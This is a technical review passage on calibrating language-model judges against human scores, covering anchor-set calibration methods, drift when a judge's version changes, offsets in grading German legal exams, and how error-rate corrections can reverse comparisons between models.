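The two graders ordered the code similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the judge's gap was 2.8 times as large as the volunteer's. This could come from a slope well above 1, or from the judge scoring raw decompiler output especially low, which would be a target-specific bias. Two average scores aren't enough to tell which. The volunteer is also a weak standard, because they had no experience of reverse engineering and exactly matched their own earlier scores only 25% of the time on four repeated pairs. The example still shows that a judge can rank outputs much as a person does but differ greatly on how much better one is than another.

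### Calibration with an anchor set

If people score a sample of the outputs, researchers can use those scores to convert the judge's scores to the human scale. Sunkavalli tried three ways to do this with an anchor set of essays. Suppose that on the anchor set the judge's scores have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the human scores have a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 160, and the correlation between them is 0.75. The judge then gives a new essay 580.

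- **Mean offset** adds the average difference, 100 points, to every score. The new essay gets 680.
- **Linear calibration** also corrects the slope. The straight line that best predicts the human scores has a slope of 0.75 × 160 / 80, or 1.5, so the essay gets 600 + 1.5 × 80 = 720.
- **Equipercentile calibration** matches ranks. If 84% of the judge's anchor scores are below 580, the essay gets the score that 84% of the human anchor scores are below. With bell-shaped scores, this is 760.

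Sunkavalli fitted each method on 100 anchor essays and tested it on 400 others, using 200 random splits. The error below is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, averaged over the judges. The last two columns are for Nova Lite with a pass mark of 600. A false fail is an essay that passes by its human score but fails by the judge's, and a false pass is the reverse. These tests were not part of the preregistered plan.

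| Calibration | Error on new essays (points) | False fails (share of all essays) | False passes (share of all essays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Most of the gain comes from removing the offset. The difference between the mean offset and linear methods is too small to be sure of. Even after calibration, Nova Lite puts 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, because adjusting the scale cannot fix its poor ranking of them. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

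Equipercentile calibration had the largest error, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting the anchors. A simpler explanation is that it gives the calibrated scores the same mean and spread as the human scores, despite the judges' imperfect correlation with them. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180, and the judges' average correlation with them is 0.515. With unlimited anchors, the best straight line would have an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or 154. Any method that matches the human scores' mean and spread would have an error of about 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or 177, unless it also improved the correlation. Both results are within a point of the reported errors.

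The best straight line is the better choice for estimating what one essay deserves. It reduces error by keeping predictions close to the average, so its scores have only about half the spread of the human scores (0.515 × 180, or 93 points). Equipercentile calibration restores the spread and makes larger errors on individual essays, but it can describe the whole group more accurately. In the table, its false fails and false passes cancel out, so the judge passes the right share of essays. With the other two methods, the judge passes 6 percentage points too many.

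Rangel and Davalos found the same trade-off. They used 100 human-scored essays to choose new boundaries between a model's score levels, which let the best model use the ends of the scale. It then gave the right score to 53% of the essays that people had scored 5 or 6, up from 9%. But errors of two points or more rose from 6.6% to 19.6% of essays, and weighted kappa fell from 0.575 to 0.538. When a model gives nearly every essay a 2, 3 or 4, there are few places to put a boundary, and essays with the same score have to move together.

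### Matching distributions as anchors arrive

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, published in November, are more favourable to equipercentile calibration. Their method, streaming quantile matching, is a version of it that updates after every new human score. It keeps a running count of how often the judge and the human raters have used each score, and converts a judge's score j with the formula

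calibrated score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's anchor scores that are j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human score with the same share at or below it. If 70% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 70% of the human scores are 4 or lower, a 3 from the judge becomes a 4.

Subasic and colleagues compared this with 16 other methods, using four judges and five datasets with scores from 1 to 5. The table gives median results on outputs that were not used to fit the methods. The distance between distributions is the average number of points scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The uncalibrated figures are calculated from the improvements the study reports.

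| Calibration | Mean absolute error | Distance from the human distribution | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

Quantile matching and linear regression performed about equally well on individual scores, but only quantile matching brought the distribution closer to the human one. This fits the trade-off in the essay audit, except that here quantile matching did not make individual scores less accurate. One likely reason is that the measure here is absolute error, which gives less weight to large mistakes than squared error does. The shorter scale may also help.

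A good match between distributions is not evidence that a judge is accurate. The formula uses the two sets of counts and ignores which human score belongs to which output, so a judge that gave random scores could match the human distribution perfectly after calibration. Subasic and colleagues found that the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

The studies agree that a small anchor set gives most of the benefit. In the essay audit, correcting the mean offset with 10, 30 and 100 anchors gave errors of 167, 162 and 160 points. For the methods that Subasic and colleagues fitted all at once, ten times as much data reduced the error by only 4.3%. The type of task mattered more than the amount of data. No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each question has its own rubric, so one conversion had to cover many standards. Judges that only label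 answers correct or incorrect need a different correction, based on their sensitivity and specificity.

An anchor set can also show whether the judge is useful at all. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to predict scores from essay length alone and reached a weighted kappa of 0.688, higher than any of the 18 models. Combining length with the average score of the three best models raised it to 0.758, about the level of agreement between human raters, so the models added information that length did not. But the formula rewards length as the raters did, whether or not the rubric justifies it. Rangel and Davalos recommend reporting the length baseline as a check but advise against using length in decisions that matter for students.

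### When the judge changes version

A calibration is valid only for the judge that produced the anchor scores. Sunkavalli's twelve judges included five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the average score on the Portuguese essays changed significantly from the older model to the newer one.

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
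| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The newer judge was harsher than the older one in three pairs and more lenient in two, and successive updates to Claude Sonnet shifted scores in opposite directions. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would see scores drop by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. Calibrating each version separately on 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

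Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would move the offset without changing agreement with people, which would make them hard to notice, but agreement, measured by weighted kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs. The change in scores is still easier to detect directly. Sunkavalli's monitor has both versions grade the same 20 essays, subtracts one score from the other for each essay, and tests whether the average difference is zero. Because the essays are the same, differences in their quality cancel out. The monitor detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

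Detecting the 19-point shift required about 100 essays. If the differences between two versions have a standard deviation of 50 points, the average over 20 essays has a standard error of 11, so a shift of 19 could easily go undetected. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5. The number of essays used for monitoring should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would matter.

Fixed anchors also help explain why scores change. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes mixing human-scored anchors into the stream of outputs that a judge grades. If a product gets worse, only its scores fall, but if the judge becomes harsher, the anchors' scores fall too. Because the anchors and their human scores are fixed, only a change in the judge can move the anchors' average by more than chance.

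Sunkavalli used models hosted on a commercial platform, so some of the shifts could have come from changes in the platform's software. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled this out by using fixed copies of open-weight models. In their preregistered study, three pairs of older and newer judges scored machine-learning research proposals, and the change from the older to the newer judge differed across pairs.

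- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by 0.33 standard deviations.
- Gemma 4 scored the weakest third of the proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, and the strongest third 0.43 higher. The average change was small (0.11 harsher, with a margin of error that included zero), so it hid a large change in how the judge separated good proposals from bad ones.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in its scores, and the problem did not appear when the same model graded code reviews.

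Tracking only the average score would have made Mistral Small 3.2 look more lenient. Zhang and Yang therefore propose running three checks on an anchor set, in the order below, before replacing an old judge with a new one. Together, the checks take about 200 calls to the judges.

| Problem | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The judge no longer separates outputs | More than half of the anchors get the same score, or sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use the new judge |
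| The order has changed | The two versions agree on the ranking less than either agrees with itself on a repeat run | Regrade everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Only the offset has changed | More than 10% of the anchors cross the cut-off | Calibrate |

The second check is strict, and all three pairs failed it on the full pool of proposals, including the Qwen pair, whose scores Zhang and Yang describe as differing mainly by an offset. With Qwen, 37% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% changed, 12 percentage points more than when the same version scored the pool twice. Calibration could correct much of the average shift but could not recover the old selection.

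Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of these results, so they tested them on two more pairs. The checks indicated that calibration was advisable for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The two versions put a proposal on opposite sides of the cut-off in 33% of cases, and calibration reduced this to 19%.

Anchors can give a wrong estimate of a judge's offset if they differ from the outputs it normally grades. Zhang and Yang chose some of their 48 anchors because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed. On the anchors, Gemma 4 looked 0.30 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3, almost three times the shift on the full pool. The anchors understated the shift for GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. A random sample of recent outputs gives a better estimate of the offset, while examples chosen for being good or bad are more useful for checking that the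 judge can still tell them apart.

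## A fixed pass mark for legal exam answers

The studies of essay grading measured judges' offsets on students' work. *BenGER* also measures them on answers by language models, in a field where the law fixes the pass mark. In *SoK*, a review of research on grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) points out that a constant offset of three points leaves a ranking unchanged but can change who passes. Nagl is also the first author of *BenGER*.

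### The exam and its markers

*BenGER*'s main part consists of 596 exam cases in German law. Each case sets out facts, and the candidate writes a full legal opinion that names the relevant rule, defines its requirements, applies them to the facts and reaches a result. A journal for law students had already published 581 of the cases. The researchers wrote the other 15 and used them to test the judges. Twelve language models each answered the 15 new cases once, which gave 180 answers.

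The judge receives the case, a reference solution and the answer, and awards up to 100 points across ten criteria. The correct result earns up to 20 points, while structure, language and form together earn only 10. An answer passes with 50 points, which corresponds to a 4 on the German scale from 0 to 18. Above the pass mark, each grade covers only three or four points, so an answer that deserves 50 points but receives 68 gets a 9 instead of a 4.

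GPT-5.4-mini was the main judge, and five other models marked the same answers with the same prompt. The human standard comes from 45 answers to the new cases. A person wrote 15 of them unaided, a person with AI help wrote 15, and a language model wrote 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each answer on the judge's criteria without knowing who had written it. The table gives each judge's offset from the reviewers' average on these 45 answers. The pass rates cover all the models' answers to the new cases.

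| Judge | Offset, model-written answers | Offset, human-written answers | Pass rate | Pass rate after removing the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.5 | 0.0 | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.4 | −2.1 | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +5.8 | +2.1 | 59% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +6.9 | +0.6 | 71% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +16.7 | +8.7 | 88% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +18.2 | +6.8 | 74% | 46% |

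### Pass rates before and after the correction

The pass rate for the same answers ranged from 58% to 88%, depending on the judge. Removing the offsets narrowed the range to 46–62%, but a gap of 16 points is still large. Nobody knows which pass rate is right, because people marked only 15 of the model-written answers.

The two extremes, Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini, show how much the correction depends on those 15 answers. Gemini graded them almost 19 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini did, but across the answers of all twelve models the gap was only about 10 points. If Gemini's true offset is smaller than 18, the correction removed too much and 46% is too low. But the error could equally be in the offset for GPT-5.4-mini, which may be well above zero on the full set. Gemini's offset is measured more precisely. Its errors on the 15 answers had a standard deviation of 8.4 points, against 16.2 for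 GPT-5.4-mini, which gives margins of error of about 5 and 9 points. Gemini was the most lenient judge but also the most consistent in its leniency, so it may be the better judge once its scores are corrected.

The order of the target models changed little from judge to judge. Removing a judge's offset doesn't change its own ranking by average score, and the other five judges' rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 with GPT-5.4-mini's. Gemini and Qwen ranked GPT-5.4 first instead of Claude Opus 4.7, but by less than a point, which is too small a gap to be meaningful with 15 answers per model.

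Adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct some judges' scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked three model-written judgments from a Polish qualifying exam for public-procurement appeals. The official committee had failed all three, with scores from 8 to 37 out of 100, but GPT-4o gave them 85 to 90. Subtracting a constant would lower GPT-4o's scores but leave them within five points of each other, while the committee's scores spanned 29 points.

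### Why pass rates exaggerate an offset

A pass rate is a threshold rate, the share of outputs whose score reaches a fixed cut-off. An offset changes it only by moving answers across the cut-off, so its effect depends on how many answers lie close by. Suppose an accurate judge gives two targets these scores on ten answers each:

- **Target A:** 44, 45, 46, 47, 48, 49, 51, 53, 56, 61
- **Target B:** 25, 30, 34, 38, 42, 62, 66, 70, 75, 78

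| Judge's offset | Average, A | Average, B | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 44 | 46 | 20% | 50% |
| 0 | 50 | 52 | 40% | 50% |
| +6 | 56 | 58 | 100% | 50% |

B's average is always two points higher than A's, but its pass rate is 30 percentage points higher under the harsh judge and 50 lower under the lenient one. The offset between the judges doesn't affect the gap in averages, but it changes the gap in pass rates because many of A's answers score near 50 and none of B's do.

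In *BenGER*, removing one point of offset lowered the overall pass rate by roughly one to two percentage points, but the effect on a single comparison can be large. On the published cases, GPT-5.4-mini passed 83% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and 25% of those by Qwen3.5 122B, a smaller relative of the Qwen judge. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a judge seven points more lenient would pass about 94% and 55% of them, respectively. The gap in pass rates would shrink from 58 percentage points to 39, while the gap in average scores would stay at 17.6 points.

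Averages and pass rates can also rank models differently under the same judge. On the new cases, Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 (69.3 against 66.6), but GPT-5.4 passed all 15 cases and Opus failed one. A developer who reports a pass rate should also report the average and show how the pass rate changes when the cut-off moves by a few points.

### What the human marks can support

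The three reviewers' highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 23.9 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points between reviewers. When GPT-5.4-mini marked the same answer three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 3.45. The model was far more consistent with itself than the reviewers were with one another, but its marks could still be consistently too high or too low.

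Large disagreements over grades are normal in this field. *BenGER* cites a 2024 study by Clemens Hufeld of 15 beginners' law exams, in which the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on the 18-point scale.

Averaging raised the intraclass correlation from 0.63 for a single reviewer to 0.84 for the mean of three, but that mean still has a standard error of about 8 points. If three reviewers give an answer an average of 55, another three could easily fail it. GPT-5.4-mini's average error on human-written answers was zero, but its score for an individual answer was typically 10.8 points from the reviewers' mean.

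A judge can therefore be calibrated to the average level of a particular group of reviewers, but not to the one correct grade for each answer. Marking more answers would not remove the group's severity. *BenGER*'s blind pool had only five members, whose training the paper compares to that of law students around their first state examination. A judge whose grades match theirs on average could still be too lenient or too harsh by the standards of official examiners.

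Sometimes even the examiners' average mark is a poor target. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models mark 15 Thai bar-exam answers on a 10-point scale. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, a case the grading rules did not cover. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The average is about 5, which is roughly the pass mark but which none of the examiners thought right. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Choosing the model that agrees best with the average would favour the majority's reading without anyone having decided that it is correct.

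Nagl suggests accepting a range of grades as correct where several are defensible, and sending any answer near the pass mark to the examiner, however confident the judge model is. He also notes that adjusting the points-to-grades conversion to match human scores changes the standard, so the examiner has to approve it.

### Calibrating only where people agree

Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, propose that in such cases a judge be calibrated only on measures that human annotators reproduce. Three annotators and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents. For each measure, the researchers divided the gap between the highest and lowest annotator by the mean of all three.

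The result was 0.11 for the accuracy of details such as order numbers, and at most 0.15 for three other measures that Singh and colleagues consider safe to calibrate. It was 0.77 for whether the agent achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something, and 0.46 for the number of turns needed to recover from an error. In one set of telecom conversations, the annotators' average counts of recovery turns were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. A correction fitted to the first annotator would be badly wrong for the third. Singh and colleagues recommend rewriting the instructions for such measures before calibrating a judge to them.

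The rule is of limited use for pass marks because the researchers compared averages over about 40 conversations at a time, and two annotators can have the same average while disagreeing about every conversation. Such agreement justifies correcting a judge's average, but not its verdict on a single case. Similarly, the reviewers' marks in *BenGER* can support an estimate of a model's average level much better than a decision about whether one answer that scored 52 should pass.

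Agreement among people also doesn't guarantee that the judge is measuring the same thing. For telecom conversations, the annotators' scores for safety in irreversible actions ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, while both judges averaged about 0.2. Singh and colleagues consider this measure a good candidate for calibration because the human scores are fairly stable. But they suspect that the judges sometimes treated a handover to a human as the safe choice and sometimes as a failure. Multiplying the judges' scores by five would bring their average close to the annotators' scores, but it wouldn't correct any such inconsistency.

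### From model-written to human-written answers

In *BenGER*, five of the six judges were more lenient towards model-written answers than human-written ones. The difference was largest for Gemini, at 11 points, and was the only one clearly larger than chance would explain. If a developer calibrated Gemini on the human-written answers, its scores for model-written answers would still be 11 points too high, and calibrating it on model-written answers would make its scores for human-written answers 11 points too low. Authorship may not be the whole cause, since the two sets of answers also differed in quality.

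This bias is target-specific, so it would distort any comparison between people and models. With GPT-5.4-mini as judge, unaided people averaged 50.0 points and passed 52% of the time. People with AI help averaged 65.7 points, about the same as the strongest models. GPT-5.4-mini's two offsets were almost equal, which supports the comparison, although each has a margin of error of at least five points.

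Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, tested the same question in mathematics. They collected 224 answers by high-school students to 14 exam problems and had language models, most of them small, play the role of students and write another 224 answers to the same problems. Experts marked both sets. The table shows how often each judge's score differed from the expert's by at least two points.

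| Judge | Model-written answers | Student answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Disagreement between human markers cannot explain these errors. A second person marked 50 of the student answers and gave the same score as the first on 82% of them, and their scores never differed by two points. However, the student answers had gone through handwriting recognition and correction by a language model, which may have made them harder to mark despite the researchers' checks.

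Changing the prompt did not help. Asking Gemini to check its marking raised its rate of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Gemini and Qwen both stayed below 40% exact agreement when shown two marked answers to the same problem. Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 badly marked student answers in a standard style, but the marks for 89% of them were still at least two points off.

The researchers do not report whether the judges were too generous on average, so it is unclear how much an offset correction would achieve. Their examples suggest that the judges are too generous only to some answers. Gemini gave one answer 11 points out of 14 where the expert gave 2, because it credited later steps that followed from an early algebra mistake. Too much credit for mistakes and their consequences was the most common cause of Gemini's large errors, and explained 26 of the 64 that the researchers examined.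 Subtracting a constant from every score would take points from correct answers too. Crediting steps that follow from a mistake is also sometimes right, because German examination law forbids penalising the same mistake twice. *BenGER*'s prompt includes an instruction to assess later steps on the candidate's own earlier result.

The two studies also differ on whether human-written or model-written answers are easier to judge. All four judges in *RealMath-Eval* were more accurate on model-written answers, but in *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated better with the reviewers' scores for human-written answers (0.76) than for model-written ones (0.64). There is no general rule for converting a calibration for one kind of answer into one for the other, so a developer who wants to grade both people and models needs human marks for a sample of each.

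## A comparison of two models that came out backwards

In *BenGER*, Gemini marked model-written answers more generously than human-written ones. A judge can also treat two models' answers differently, and the worse model may then score higher. This problem is easiest to analyse when the judge labels each answer correct or incorrect, because two error rates then describe how often it is wrong.

### From error rates to pass rates

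As before, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. Youden's J combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that guesses, or that passes every answer, has a J of 0.

The answers that a judge passes are the correct ones it recognises plus the incorrect ones it misses:

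judged pass rate = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy)

Collecting the terms that contain true accuracy gives a straight line:

judged pass rate = J × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

J is the slope of this line, so a J below 1 compresses differences between models. The last term is the pass rate that a model with no correct answers would get.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and so a J of 0.6, grades 100 answers from each of two models. The last column shows what happens if the judge misses more of the weaker model's mistakes, perhaps because that model's wrong answers are more persuasive.

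| | Stronger model | Weaker model | Weaker model, specificity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 54 | 45 | 45 |
| Incorrect answers that the judge passes | 12 | 15 | 25 |
| Judged pass rate | 66% | 60% | 70% |

When the judge has the same error rates for both models, both scores are wrong and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the stronger model still ranks first. When the judge's specificity falls to 0.5 for the weaker model alone, that model scores 70% and ranks above the stronger one.

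### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If a developer knows the judge's error rates, the equation can be solved for true accuracy:

true accuracy = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. For the stronger model in the example, it gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 60%, which is the correct figure.

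In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The estimate of true accuracy then has this approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + a² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judged pass rate on n answers, a is the corrected accuracy, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of truly incorrect and truly correct answers in the calibration set. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. Lee and colleagues make slight adjustments for small samples.

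They simulated a judge with the same error rates as the one above, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Ordinary 95% intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, except when it was near 75%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel out. The corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

The corrected intervals are wide, however. For the stronger model, with 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in the calibration set, the margin of error is about 9.7 points. Even with unlimited test answers it would be 8.4 points, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain. In this case the developer would do better to ignore the judge and have people grade 200 of the model's answers chosen at random, which would give a margin of 6.8 points.

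Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human grading with the same number of labels. Even at the most favourable target accuracy, 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85. None of their seven judges was good enough on human votes from Chatbot Arena, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

They give an example in which about 200 calibration labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge in that example passes 30% of the answers, which for this judge implies a true accuracy of zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it stops at zero. For a model with 60% accuracy, the variance formula gives about 560 labels for that width, split equally between correct and incorrect answers.

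At that price, developers have a strong incentive to measure the judge's error rates once, on one model's answers, and reuse them for every other model. In the example, they would apply a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 to both models. This correction changes the stronger model's score from 66% to 60% and the weaker model's from 70% to 67%, so the weaker model's lead grows from 4 points to almost 7.

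Subtracting one corrected score from the other shows why:

corrected difference = difference in judged pass rates / J

Specificity has cancelled out, and J is between 0 and 1 for any useful but imperfect judge. Applying the same correction to both models therefore enlarges any difference between their scores without changing its direction. This restores the true gap if the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If the error rates differ enough to reverse the order, the correction widens the gap in the wrong direction.

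### Gemma 3 against Qwen 2.5

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) produced this failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, so their true accuracy was known. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer.

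One third of the questions served as the calibration set and the rest as the test set. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models. This imitates the situation of a developer who has labels for an existing model and wants to assess another model without buying more labels.

| Subject | Judge | Sensitivity, Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | Specificity, Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 | J, Gemma 3 / Qwen 2.5 |
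|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.75 / 0.99 | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.09 / 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 / 0.98 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.67 |

The next table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 in percentage points. A negative number puts Qwen ahead.

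| Subject | Judge | True lead | Raw scores | Shared correction | Separate error rates for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, both judges scored the better model well below Qwen. The shared correction made Qwen's false lead 2.6 times as large under Mistral Large and 1.9 times as large under Gemma 4 31B. The 95% intervals for the raw and shared-correction estimates all excluded zero, so a developer would have confidently reported that Qwen was better.

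The judges' sensitivity differs more between the two models than their specificity does, although Fiedler emphasises their low specificity for Gemma. Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Since Gemma was right on 76.6% of the test questions, that difference alone would lower its judged pass rate by about 19 points.

The corrected levels were even further off than the comparison. Mistral Large passed 69.9% of Gemma's biology answers. Correcting this with Qwen's error rates gives (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / 0.382, or about 24%, but Gemma's true accuracy was 77%. Even Qwen, corrected with its own error rates, scored 58% instead of 72%. When J is 0.38, the correction turns a one-point error in the judged pass rate into a 2.6-point error.

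Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals were too wide to be useful. For biology with Mistral Large, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but the raw scores and the shared correction both showed a clear lead for Qwen under both judges, again with intervals that excluded zero. A small difference in error rates matters most when the models are this close, because it doesn't have to outweigh a real gap.

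Errors in absolute scores can also cancel by luck. In law, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but the true figures were 33% and 31%. Because both scores were 39 points too high, the raw difference of 2.5 points was almost exactly right. On the same questions, Gemma 4 31B scored Gemma 3 four points below Qwen.

These results depend on what counts as a judge's mistake. The answer key covered only the final choice, while the judges assessed the reasoning, and a model can reach the right option through a bad argument. Some of the judges' rejections may therefore have been fair. Their pass rates would still be poor estimates of accuracy, which Fiedler wanted to measure.

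### How error rates come to differ

If a developer uses error rates measured on model B to correct model A's score, the resulting error is

[A's accuracy × difference in sensitivity − (1 − A's accuracy) × difference in specificity] / J for B

where each difference is the judge's rate for A minus its rate for B. In the opening example, this is −0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) / 0.6, or 17 points, which is how 50% became 67%.

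Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning not to share the correction. The difference was clear in biology, where the intervals were far from zero. The shared correction also failed in mathematics, where the difference was not clear. With Mistral Large, the difference in J was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02. According to the formula, a difference of that size would make Gemma's corrected score about 5 points too low, which is most of the observed 7-point error.

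A mismatch can also leave J unchanged. If sensitivity is 0.1 higher for A and specificity is 0.1 lower, J is the same for both models, but both differences raise A's score. At a J of 0.6, the shared correction would make A's accuracy 17 points too high. Something close to this happened in engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma (0.64) than for Qwen (0.80). Its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma, which partly offset the gap, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead, when its true lead was 1.2 points. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

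A judge can treat a model differently without recognising it. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions. The judges' sensitivities were 0.84 to 0.88 on the shortest third of the runs and only 0.18 to 0.48 on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, because long runs may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

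Suppose a judge recognises 88% of successes in short runs and 36% in long ones. If 80% of one agent's successes come in short runs, the judge's overall sensitivity for that agent is 78%. If only 40% of another agent's successes do, the judge's sensitivity for that agent is 57%. The judge applies the same standard to both agents but misses more of the slower agent's successes.

In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues gave the shared correction the exact average error rates for the calibration runs. It still never produced the right ranking in 250 trials, and its largest average error for any agent was 24.5 points. Polling the judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't reliably fix this, because the majority is wrong even more often than a single verdict where the judge is usually wrong, as it may be on long successful runs.

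Measuring error rates separately for each type of run is better in principle but requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 types by length, task and tool use. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the runs they wanted to grade belonged to types with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures, compared with 80% with 4,800 labels.

A judge weaker than the models it grades can systematically rank them in reverse order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for yes-or-no questions when the judge marks answers against its own and every model it grades is right wherever the judge is right. Suppose the judge answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and 5 others right, and model B gets the same 80 and 10 others.

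The judge marks both models correct on the 80 shared questions. It marks A wrong on the 5 extra questions that A got right, and correct on the 15 that A and the judge both got wrong, because their answers match. A therefore scores 95%. B is the better model but scores only 90%, because every improvement beyond the judge's own ability lowers a model's score.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined a scorer that combined fixed rules with a language-model judge to find invented facts in six models' answers about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. The scorer had good pooled statistics but unequal error rates. Although the study compared prompts instead of models, the algebra is the same.

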